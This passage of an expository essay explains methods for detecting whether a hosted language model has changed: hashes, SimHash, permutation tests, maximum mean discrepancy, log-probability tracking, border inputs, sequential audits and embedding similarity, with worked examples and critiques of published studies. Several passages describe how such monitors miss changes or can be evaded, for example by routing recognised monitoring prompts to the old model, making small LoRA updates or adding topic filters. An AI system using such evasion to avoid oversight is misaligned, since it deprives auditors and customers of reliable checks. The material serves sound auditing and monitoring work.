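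This works for requests because a programmer can list the harmless differences in advance, which nobody can do for prose. Suppose a model returns JSON with one field for its decision on the rush-hour charge and another for its reason. Sorting the fields removes differences in their order, but the reasons "traffic would move faster" and "journeys would be shorter" still produce different hashes. More aggressive normalising soon removes content. Stripping punctuation turns −5% into 5%, and stripping the spaces at the start of lines can change what Python code does.

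The observer could instead hash only the label, meaning the part of the answer that states the position, such as the chosen option in a multiple-choice question. This removes most false alarms, since labels varied much less often than text in Suzuki's test. But once a program has extracted the labels, it can compare them directly, so hashing them adds nothing. The labels still vary by chance, however well the program extracts them. Hashing them would also still miss changes, because the calculation above was about one-word answers, which are themselves labels.

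Free prose often has no label to extract. The observer can ask the model to reply only "yes" or "no", but this is a different prompt with its own output distribution. A model that would have written "Yes, provided the buses improve first" must either drop the condition or answer "no".

Measures of similarity avoid the all-or-nothing verdict of a hash. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, counted in characters or in words. *Word overlap* is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Compare three answers with "The city should introduce the charge":

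| Other answer | Position | Edit distance in words | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city should introduce the levy | Same | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| The city should not introduce the charge | Opposite | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| A charge makes sense here | Same | 6 | 1 of 9 |

The answer that contradicts the original has the highest overlap of the three. Any cut-off low enough to accept both answers that agree with the original will also accept the one that contradicts it. Longer answers make this worse, because adding a single "not" to 200 words can reverse the meaning while barely changing the overlap.

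Specialists in digital forensics, who search seized computers for copies of known files, have met the same difficulty. In *Approximate Matching*, a guide to the field's terminology, Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues (2014) note that comparing bytes assumes that things people perceive as similar have similar bytes, which is not always true. They give the example of a remote login program to which somebody has added a backdoor. The altered program closely resembles the original, so a security team that admitted every file resembling a trusted one would let it through. They add that similarity depends on which features one compares. The strings "ababa" and "cdcdc" have the same pattern but no letters in common.

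There are even hashes that preserve similarity. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, tested one called SimHash on 8 billion web pages at Google. It reduces a page to a fingerprint of 64 bits as follows:

1. A program breaks the page into features, roughly its words, and gives each one a weight.
2. It computes an ordinary 64-bit hash of each feature.
3. It keeps 64 running totals, one for each bit position, all starting at zero. For each feature, it adds the weight to a total if the feature's hash has a 1 in that position and subtracts the weight if it has a 0.
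4. Each bit of the fingerprint is 1 if the corresponding total is positive and 0 if it isn't.

Each word affects each total only slightly, so pages with mostly the same words get mostly the same bits. Manku and colleagues found it reasonable to treat two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most 3 of the 64 bits. They wanted the search engine to ignore differences in advertisements, visitor counters and timestamps, and SimHash works well for this purpose.

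The same tolerance is a defect when comparing positions. If an answer has 200 different words of equal weight, adding "not" to reverse its meaning moves each total by only 1. A typical total is around 14 in size, so only the few that were already close to zero can change sign. On average fewer than two of the 64 bits flip, and the reversed answer will usually count as a near-duplicate. Before computing the fingerprint, programs also commonly discard very frequent words that are little help in identifying a page's topic, and many standard lists of such words include "not". If "not" is discarded, the two answers have identical fingerprints. But a rewording that shares few words with the original gets a fingerprint about as far from the original's as an unrelated page's would be.

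None of these repairs addresses the missed changes either, since each still compares one old answer with one new answer.

### When the server is deterministic

Hashes are much more informative when an unchanged model always gives the same text. An engineer can arrange this on a private server with batch-invariant kernels, fixed hardware and software settings, and temperature 0. One answer then has probability 1, so M equals 1, there are no false alarms, and a single mismatch proves that something in the system has changed. The engineer could save hashes of the answers to a few hundred prompts, rerun the prompts after every software update and read only the answers whose hashes have changed.

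A different hash could come from a different GPU or a new scheduling limit as easily as from new weights. The hash also changes whether the new answer adds a comma or reverses the recommendation, so somebody still has to compare the meaning of the two answers.

A match proves less than one might hope, too, because token probabilities can shift a long way without altering the text at temperature 0.

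### What hashes do well

A hash is a very good way to prove that nobody has altered a record. A researcher who collects a baseline in January can immediately publish the hash of the whole file. In June, anyone can hash the file again, and if the hashes match, the researcher has not edited the January answers to make a change look larger. AELITIUM's developer advertised the program mainly for this kind of proof in the version before 0.2.4, and that claim is sound.

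A hash can reveal that a file was changed only if whoever might change the file can't also change the hash. According to AELITIUM's documentation, an attacker who controls both the record and the stored hash can replace them together. A record can also be fabricated from the start, since anyone can type an invented answer into a file and hash it correctly. An outside authority that signs and dates the hash can prove when the record existed, but not that a model wrote the answer.

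Omissions are harder to rule out. If a researcher runs a prompt 50 times and saves only the 10 most alarming answers, all 10 hashes will be valid. This matters especially for a baseline, which is meant to estimate how often the model gives each answer, because selecting answers distorts those frequencies. One safeguard is an independent program that records every request as it is sent, so that the researcher never chooses which runs to keep.

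Hashes can also confirm that two requests were the same. This check is useful before investigating why two answers differ, because a stray space or an altered setting is easy to overlook. But the request hash covers only what the customer sent, not what the provider adds, such as a system prompt.

Caching relies on the same check. A program can store each answer under the hash of its request and return it when an identical request arrives, which saves the time and money of running the model again. Exact matching makes this safe. If the program ignored small differences, someone who asked whether a drug is safe in pregnancy could get the stored answer to whether it is *not* safe.

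However, matching hashes can be misleading when responses are cached. Twenty identical requests might all return the same stored answer, so the hashes would match even though the observer had collected only one run. That run might also date from before the latest update.

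## Can a changed model be detected without reading its answers for meaning?

A changed model can be detected without reading its answers for meaning, sometimes from a single token of output per request. The observer has to compare two samples of answers instead of two individual answers. A *two-sample test* measures how surprising the difference between the samples would be if both came from the same distribution. A program can run one by counting matching characters or comparing token probabilities. But most such tests react to any change in the output distribution, including a change that affects only wording.

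### A permutation test by hand

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question "A" all four times it is asked in January and "B" all four times it is asked in June. If the model has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the eight answers were equally likely to arrive in any order. An observer can therefore run a *permutation test*, which pools the answers, divides them into two groups of four in every possible way, and counts how many of these splits separate the answers as sharply as the real dates do.

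There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose the four answers for the first group. One puts all the "A" answers there, one puts all the "B" answers there, and the other 68 mix them. The two-sided p-value, which is the share of splits at least as extreme as the real one in either direction, is 2/70, or about 0.029. If the observer raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, an unchanged model will cause an alarm in at most 5% of such tests.

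A less clear-cut result is much weaker evidence. Suppose the model answers "A" three times out of four in January and once out of four in June. Of the 70 splits, 34 produce a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 0.49. With three answers from each date, even a complete reversal has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.1, so the test could never detect a change at the 0.05 level. Real comparisons use larger samples, which have too many splits to check them all. Two groups of 50 have about 10²⁹, so a computer shuffles the answers at random, perhaps a thousand times, and uses those splits instead.

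The test assumes that the answers would be interchangeable if nothing had changed, but hosted services can violate this assumption. With sticky routing, twenty answers from one session are closer to one observation than to twenty. The test would probably also have flagged the difference between Suzuki's two days of Gemini outputs. Spreading the runs over many hours and several accounts reduces this problem.

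### When no two answers are identical

Counting identical answers fails for long texts. If all eight answers are different, every split has zero exact matches, so the p-value is 1 regardless of their content. The test needs a measure of partial similarity.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the starting point for most later work, used a distance between distributions called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It is calculated from a *kernel*, which here means a score for how similar two texts are and has nothing to do with GPU kernels. For one prompt,

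MMD = (average similarity of two baseline answers) + (average similarity of two later answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a baseline answer and a later answer)

If nothing has changed, answers from different dates should resemble each other as much as answers from the same date do, and the result should be close to zero.

The simplest kernel is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives one-word answers about the rush-hour charge, and its share of "yes" falls from 70% in January to 40% in June. Two January answers match with probability 0.58, two June answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.46, so the MMD is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. Comparing one old hash with one new one depends only on the match rate between old and new answers. If a model moves from "yes" half the time to "yes" every time, that rate is 0.5, the same as if nothing had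 changed, so the comparison cannot detect the change. The MMD for that change is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The choice of kernel determines which changes the test can detect. If the kernel compares only whether each answer passes an automatic check, the test can detect only changes in accuracy. The exact-match kernel could detect any difference with enough samples, but long answers match so rarely that the observer would need an enormous number of them. Gao and colleagues chose a kernel related to the *Hamming distance*. It lines up two texts from the start, pads the shorter one, and counts the positions where their tokens match.

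This kernel is a crude measure of wording alone. If we count in words for simplicity, "The city should introduce the charge" agrees with "The city should introduce the levy" in five positions. It agrees with "The city should not introduce the charge" in only three, because the extra word shifts everything after it, and with "Yes, the city should introduce the charge" in none, because every word is shifted. This matters less than one might expect, because extra words shift the text in both samples, and the test depends on whether they do so more between dates than within a single date.

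In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues asked five models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in several languages, with answers of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They compared each model with versions of itself that had been quantized or had a watermark (a statistical pattern that lets the provider recognise its own text). With an average of 10 answers per prompt from each version, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real change about three times in four. It was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. The test detected every replacement of one model with another, except for some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

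They then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An *endpoint* is one model as served by one provider. Since a provider might reasonably use either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They flagged eleven. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of Together's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together did not learn of the results before publication.

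That audit compared providers with published weights, but the same calculation works for two dates if the baseline is an earlier sample from the same endpoint. Stability Monitor, the system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, does this continuously. It sends 800 requests to build each "fingerprint" of an endpoint, with several short answers to each of a fixed set of prompts. It converts every answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, and computes the *energy distance* for each prompt:

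E = 2 × (average distance between a baseline answer and a later answer) − (average distance between two baseline answers) − (average distance between two later answers)

The signs are the reverse of those in the MMD because the energy distance uses distance instead of similarity. For the four "A" and four "B" answers, with "A" placed at 0 and "B" at 1, the energy distance is 2, and the MMD with the exact-match kernel is also 2. Stability Monitor adds the energy distances across prompts and computes a p-value by shuffling the answers to each prompt between the two dates. Embeddings carry some information about content, but the test uses them only to decide whether the samples differ, so an alarm doesn't show whether the content or the wording changed.

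Checking an endpoint every few hours also raises the risk of false alarms. An observer who runs a test at the 5% level every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Stability Monitor instead uses a method designed for repeated checks, which accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints. It keeps the same baseline until it detects a change, so that gradual drift can add up. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline.

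### One token at a time

Sending eight hundred requests every few hours is expensive for anyone who wants to monitor hundreds of endpoints. Some providers offer a cheaper source of information by returning, along with the chosen token, the *log probabilities* (natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. With these, a fall in the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.55 would be visible even if the text at temperature 0 stayed identical.

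Log probabilities also vary slightly between runs, because of the rounding effects behind other nondeterminism, so checking whether two lists are equal would cause constant false alarms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, treat each list as a sample. They send the one-letter prompt "x" repeatedly on two occasions, request one token of output each time, and average the log probability of every token within each occasion. The test statistic is

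S = the average, over all tokens seen, of |mean log probability on the first occasion − mean log probability on the second|

If one token moves from −1.0 to −1.3 and another from −2.0 to −1.9, S is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. A token missing from one list gets the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

To compare methods, they made 290 altered versions of five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They retrained some on as little as one example, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. The table gives each method's *AUC*, roughly the probability that its statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

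| Method | What the method compares | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of 50-token answers | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

Log Probability Tracking costs far less than the benchmark method, but it is only slightly more accurate overall, and the intervals overlap. Its advantage is clearest on small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the benchmark method needed one in sixteen to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. Many of the alterations were deliberately tiny, so Model Equality Testing's low score doesn't contradict its earlier success with quantized and substituted models.

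Log Probability Tracking works only where providers return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, did so. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, rounding differences between runs then decide which token appears, so the answer varies. A tiny change to the weights will usually push one token clearly ahead, and the model then gives that token every time. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is already well ahead, the same change would have no visible effect.

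An observer can find border inputs without inside access to the model by trying thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that give more than one answer. The observer then samples each border input 50 times to establish a baseline, and only three times at each later check. Three answers from one prompt would be far too few, because an unchanged model that returns each of two tokens half the time will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The observer therefore uses five prompts, computes the *total variation distance* for each (half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies), and averages the results.

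If the baseline is an even split between two tokens, three identical answers to a prompt give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one result gives about 0.17. An unchanged model averages 0.25, and a model that now always gives the same answer to a given prompt scores 0.5. An unchanged model would score 0.5 only if all five prompts each produced three identical answers, which would happen about once in a thousand checks, assuming independent draws.

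In tests on nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. It outperformed the benchmark method in this second comparison, the reverse of their order in the first. The ranking of the older methods therefore depends on how they are configured and which changes the researchers include. The same research group designed the collection of altered models and both winning methods.

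Border inputs exist largely because hosted services are not deterministic. On a deterministic server the search would find none, but a plain hash would work well there. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one border input among 2,000 prompts. The search failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which also hid the first token. The method is also harder to use on models that no longer accept a temperature setting, because it relies on temperatures at or near 0.

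### What the monitors found

Chauvin and colleagues used Log Probability Tracking to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They had no way of knowing when a model had really changed, so they needed a rule for declaring a change. They compared each day's 24 readings with the previous day's and tracked the usual size and spread of S for each endpoint. They declared a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less probable.

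This strict rule guards against false alarms on erratic endpoints, but it misses small changes. It also misses shifts spread over several weeks, because it compares only neighbouring days. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

The rule produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Thirty-four were on models with published weights, which customers might have expected to stay the same. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider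 confirmed a specific change. Most of the jumps are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but their causes remain unknown.

The border-input method has one better-documented success. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition, including Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at Together AI. The company's public changelog shows that it redirected requests for this model to a larger one, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January 2026. Two of the other changes may correspond to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model, although they occurred at other providers.

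Stability Monitor's results vary even more between providers. In November 2025 it compared companies serving one open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. It detected no changes in the endpoint run by Moonshot, which made the model, but it reported a change at nearly every new fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint. DeepInfra is very unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. Requests that reach differently configured machines at different times could produce the same pattern, and an endpoint like that has no stable baseline to compare with.

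### Alarms when no position has changed

In December 2025 Stability Monitor reported a change at another provider, Parasail. This time the company explained that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to a different hardware provider. The alarm was correct, because the output distribution had changed, but nothing suggests that the model had started to give different advice. Log Probability Tracking flagged an even more superficial change at the provider Chutes. The names of the most likely tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a change in how the software converts tokens to text.

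A test that responds to everything also doesn't rank changes by importance. In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected new serving software and a switch to 8-bit weights at the next hourly fingerprint, but needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Yet the temperature change predictably affects positions. If the choice between "yes" and "no" depends on one token, and "yes" has a 70% share at 0.7, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises that share to about 73%. New serving software may shift the share much less.

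The size of a measured change is only a rough guide to its consequences. On programming tasks, where a program can check the answers, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs had a large MMD but almost equal accuracy, often because both endpoints failed nearly everything in different ways. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how far seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models departed from a trusted reference and found little association with accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. Versions with occasional extreme departures did worse on longer programming tasks as those tasks required more output. Seven versions are too few to settle the matter, but measuring the average deviation in text clearly can't replace measuring what the answers assert.

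The problem is especially serious for anyone checking whether a provider serves the model it advertises. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took five models and varied the instructions, the temperature and whether the prompt included retrieved documents. Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials in which the underlying model was the same, compared with 1 of 16 in an earlier test without these variations. The researchers were promoting a rival method, which uses prompts for obscure numbers that the genuine model recalls consistently, rightly or wrongly, and it raised no false alarms in the same trials. But the 29 alarms are mistakes only if the test is used to tell which model answered, because new instructions and a new temperature do change the output distribution, which the test is meant to detect.

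Raising the threshold until ordinary variation no longer triggers an alarm can make the test miss real changes. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated Model Equality Testing to tolerate the temperatures, default instructions and penalties on repeated words that honest providers use. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test had no power to detect a provider that secretly sent 10% of requests to a different model. The company was promoting its own method, and its main comparison used only two answers per prompt from each side. But a separate check with ten answers per prompt gave the same result, even when the other model answered 25% of requests.

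API-TAIL's alternative treats the two sources of variation differently. It first finds the temperature that best explains the whole batch of answers, then counts the individual answers that are still very improbable under the genuine model. This detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However, the method requires access to the model's weights and does not measure which positions the answers take. A genuine model whose answers have shifted from 70% in favour of the charge to 40% could pass, because arguments on both sides may be probable under its original weights.

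Researchers who build sensitive monitors generally don't claim that every alarm matters. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are fine but that providers should disclose them so customers can check their own uses. An auditor could run an hourly check for 14 cents a year and, when it detects a change, pay to collect and read a few hundred answers.

### Changes that neutral prompts miss

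Using the test in this way assumes that an important change will show up in its results. Retraining probably will in most cases, because it typically adjusts all of a model's weights, and those weights help to compute the answer to every prompt. When Gao and colleagues retrained Llama-3 8B on program code, their test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. Chauvin and colleagues rely on the same effect when they monitor a model using only the letter "x". The test would probably also detect an extra line in the system prompt, because the model processes that line before every user's message.

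The effect can be very faint, though. LoRA, a popular and inexpensive form of retraining, restricts the changes to a small set of adjustments. After one training step on a small Qwen model, LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary retraining did. The change was hard to detect with any of the methods in the first comparison.

Other changes don't affect the answers to neutral prompts. If a provider adds a filter that refuses questions about one election, or sends those questions to a different model, the answer to "x" still comes from the same weights with the same probabilities. Log Probability Tracking would find no change however often it ran. A larger set of prompts helps only if it covers the subject. If one prompt in a set of 25 concerns the election and its answer reverses, averaging across all the prompts shrinks the effect to a twenty-fifth of its size, and random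 variation in the other 24 may hide it. The observer can test each prompt separately, but then has to allow for 25 chances of a false alarm.

A test that checks only the first token can miss a model that begins its answer as before and then recommends something else. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token, although they consider such cases rare. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep sending them to the old model.

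If a test detects no change, that is weak evidence that the model has stayed the same on subjects the test did not cover. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller serves the model it claims to, because the test covers only the prompts the researchers sampled.

### Testing a chosen behaviour

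An observer who cares about one behaviour can measure that behaviour alone. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Richter, He and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 for some property, such as toxicity, and test whether the distribution of scores has changed. Two answers with the same score count as the same, even if their wording is entirely different.

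Their test is *sequential*, which means that the auditor can check the result after every prompt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, the old and the new model each produce an answer, with scores *b* and *b*′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each score to a number between −½ and ½. The auditor's wealth is then multiplied by

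(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / exp(ε)

In the simplest case, the tolerance ε is 0, so the divisor is 1. If the two models have the same distribution of scores, φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) are equal on average, so the bet is fair and no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The probability that the auditor's wealth reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test continues, so reaching 20 counts as a detection at the 5% level. If the scores have shifted, the network learns which scores have become more or less common, and the winnings compound. At a gain of 10% per prompt, the auditor would reach 20 after 32 prompts.

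A positive ε makes each bet slightly unfavourable to the auditor. The auditor's winnings tend to grow only if the shift is large enough to outweigh this disadvantage, so smaller shifts don't cause alarms beyond the permitted rate. Choosing ε requires a judgement about which differences matter. Richter and colleagues suggest measuring how far the scores move under a change that everyone accepts. In one test they used the effect of altering Llama 3's sampling settings, which gave ε = 0.0038.

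The researchers first used the version with no tolerance, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whose safety training they had removed in stages. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%. They then retrained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary language tasks unrelated to toxicity. Toxicity rose in all five cases, and the test detected every increase at low tolerances. One of the five retrained models became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

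In a test of translation quality, the tolerance was the size of the change caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. After 100 prompts, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly every trial.

The test can miss a behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger, as Richter and colleagues point out. It also needs the old model's answer to each prompt, so an auditor of a hosted service must already have a baseline. It can find changes only in the property the auditor chose to score, so a toxicity audit would not reveal that a model had reversed its advice on the rush-hour charge if its answers stayed polite.

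To detect that reversal, an auditor could score each answer 1 if it recommends the charge and 0 if it doesn't. The average score would be the share S(*a*) of answers that take this position, which the auditor could compare between the two dates. Rewording an answer would not change its score, and new hardware would matter only if it changed the share. Richter and colleagues could use existing software to score toxicity and translation quality, but scoring a recommendation written in ordinary prose requires a way to recognise that "A charge makes sense here" and "The city should introduce the charge" deserve the same score.

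## Can embedding similarity tell a rewording from a changed answer?

Embedding similarity can recognise a rewording, but it can't reliably detect a changed answer. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and a good one produces similar lists for "A charge makes sense here" and "The city should introduce the charge", although the sentences share hardly any words. Hashes and word overlap can't detect this similarity in meaning, so many studies of repeated answers rely on embeddings. But "The city should not introduce the charge" usually produces a similar list too, so a high similarity score doesn't show that two answers give the same advice.

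### How a text becomes a list of numbers

An embedding model is a neural network, often far smaller than the model behind a chatbot. It splits a text into tokens, computes a list of numbers for each token based on the token and those around it, and combines these lists into one for the whole text, commonly by averaging them. The free model all-mpnet-base-v2, or MPNet for short, has 110 million parameters and produces 768 numbers per text.

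A program then compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of *a* · *a*. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first list to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because it depends only on direction. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, but −1 does not mean "opposite meaning". *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences with their direct negations, and the scores fell between 0.6 and 1 for every embedding model tested.

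The reason lies largely in how developers train these models. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, describe the usual method, *contrastive* training, which starts from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. For a text *q* with partner *p*⁺ and a set of other texts *p*⁻, training reduces the quantity

−log [ exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁺)) / (exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁻))) ]

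which is small when *q* is much more similar to its partner than to the others. In the ordinary version, the others are simply the partners of other texts in the same batch. If *q* is about road charges and the others are about polar bears and share prices, topic alone is enough to identify the partner. Nothing in that batch penalises the model for putting "should" and "should not" in nearly the same place. Truong and colleagues also point to an older cause. Language models learn words from the words around them, and "safe" and "dangerous" turn up in much the same company.

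### Scoring a whole sample

The *mean pairwise similarity* of *R* answers to one prompt is the average cosine between their embeddings over all *R*(*R* − 1)/2 pairs, or 435 pairs for 30 answers. The usual alternative is to average the *R* embeddings to get the *centroid*, then average the cosine between each answer's embedding and the centroid.

The same sample scores higher on the centroid measure than on the pairwise measure. If *R* answers have embeddings of length 1 and a mean pairwise similarity of *s*, their mean similarity to the centroid is √(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*R*). For example, ten answers with a pairwise score of 0.90 have a centroid score of 0.954.

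To compare two dates, the observer needs three average similarities: among baseline answers (*B*), among later answers (*L*), and between baseline and later answers (*C*). If the model has not changed, all three should agree apart from chance, so *C* should be close to *B*. A *C* of 0.88 is a marked drop from a *B* of 0.95 but no drop from a *B* of 0.86. *B* + *L* − 2*C* is again the maximum mean discrepancy, with cosine similarity as the kernel, and a permutation test can turn it into a p-value.

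The comparison needs *C* because high values of *B* and *L* show only that the answers on each date resemble one another. Both could be high even if every January answer favoured the rush-hour charge and every June answer opposed it. The centroid measure has a slight bias because each baseline answer helped to form the baseline centroid, and so lies closer to it on average than a new answer from the same unchanged model would. In the example with ten answers, the expected scores are 0.954 for a baseline answer and 0.943 for a new one. Recomputing the centroid without the answer being compared removes the bias.

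### Thirty answers to each question about bird flu

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, used both pairwise similarity and centroids to compare answers about H5N1 bird flu, a subject where changed advice could do harm. They paraphrased 15 questions from Reddit, such as whether thoroughly cooked meat from infected poultry is safe and whether the virus can pass to a baby through breastfeeding. They sent each question to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash 30 times at temperature 1.

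They also rewrote each question in five ways, each with a different instruction for how to reason: think step by step, compare the possible explanations, infer the answer intuitively from past cases, analyse the mechanism, or start with a prior belief and update it. They sent each rewritten question to each model 30 times as well, bringing the total to 5,400 answers.

Their *repeatability* score is the mean pairwise similarity of the 30 answers to an original question, using MPNet. For *reproducibility*, they averaged the 30 embeddings for each reframing into a centroid and took the mean cosine over the ten pairs of centroids. They then rescaled both scores with the formula (*S* + 1)/2. Undoing that step gives the raw cosines:

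| Score | GPT-5, published | GPT-5, raw | Gemini 3 Flash, published | Gemini 3 Flash, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats of the same question | 0.932 | 0.864 | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| Across five reframings | 0.962 | 0.924 | 0.966 | 0.932 |

So the published range of 0.93 to 0.97 corresponds to cosines of 0.86 to 0.94. The rescaling halves every score's distance from 1 and would turn a cosine of 0 into 0.5. It makes sense only if negative cosines occur. Dalla Pria and colleagues describe values near −1 as opposite meaning, but Cao's results suggest that contradictory answers would score nowhere near −1. GPT-5's lowest-scoring question, on whether reduced testing could explain the fall in reported cases, scored 0.87 on the published scale, a cosine of 0.74.

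The paper's main statistical finding is that GPT-5 was more consistent across reframings, which told it to reason in five different ways, than across repeats of one question (p = 0.0003). The reframing score was higher on 13 of the 15 questions. This result more likely comes from the method of calculation than from GPT-5's behaviour, because averaging 30 embeddings cancels most of the variation between runs before the comparison.

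We can work out what the reproducibility score would be if reframing had no effect at all. All the answers to a question would then come from one distribution, with pairwise similarity *s*. The product of two centroids is an average of products between different answers, so it comes to about *s*. The squared length of one centroid is an average of 900 products. In 30 of them an answer meets itself, which gives 1, and the other 870 average *s*. The expected cosine is therefore about

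*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/30)

For GPT-5, with *s* = 0.864, the formula gives 0.995, or 0.997 on the published scale, if reframing makes no difference. Dalla Pria and colleagues obtained 0.962, which is well below that. Gemini 3 Flash's two scores were statistically indistinguishable, but its observed score of 0.966 was also below the 0.999 that the formula gives for reframings with no effect.

Reversing the averaging gives an estimated cosine of about 0.80 between two individual GPT-5 answers to different reframings, compared with 0.86 between two answers to the same question. This assumes that repeats of a reframed question vary as much as repeats of the original, which the paper does not report. They might vary less, since GPT-5's reframed answers were much longer, averaging 2,580 tokens against 1,586. But if both scores had used the same prompts and the pairwise method, the surprising order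 could have arisen only by chance, because answers to different framings can't be more alike on average than answers to the same framing. For two framings with mean embeddings *m*₁ and *m*₂, the product *m*₁ · *m*₂ can never exceed the average of |*m*₁|² and |*m*₂|².

The paper partly recognises the problem. It lists as limitations that averaging smooths out noise within each reframing, may systematically raise the scores, and means they shouldn't be compared with reproducibility scores from pairwise methods. Yet its main test compares a centroid score with a pairwise one. It also warns that consistent answers may still be wrong, and that Gemini 3 Flash is a lighter product than GPT-5, so differences between the two may not reflect differences between their developers.

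Dalla Pria and colleagues conclude that someone who repeats or rephrases a question will probably get an answer with the same central meaning. This is hard to accept on the scores alone, because they removed common English words before computing the embeddings. If their list included "not", as many do, "safe to eat" and "not safe to eat" became the same text. They repeated the analysis without this step and with three other embedding models. The four models agreed closely on which questions had the most repeatable answers for GPT-5 (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less closely for Gemini 3 Flash (0.71). Even close agreement offers limited reassurance, because embedding models trained in similar ways can miss the same differences in meaning.

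### Negation, opposing arguments and changed numbers

MPNet has a large blind spot for contradiction. Truong and colleagues compared three sentences with "Global warming is real", first using MPNet and then a version they had retrained to respond to negation:

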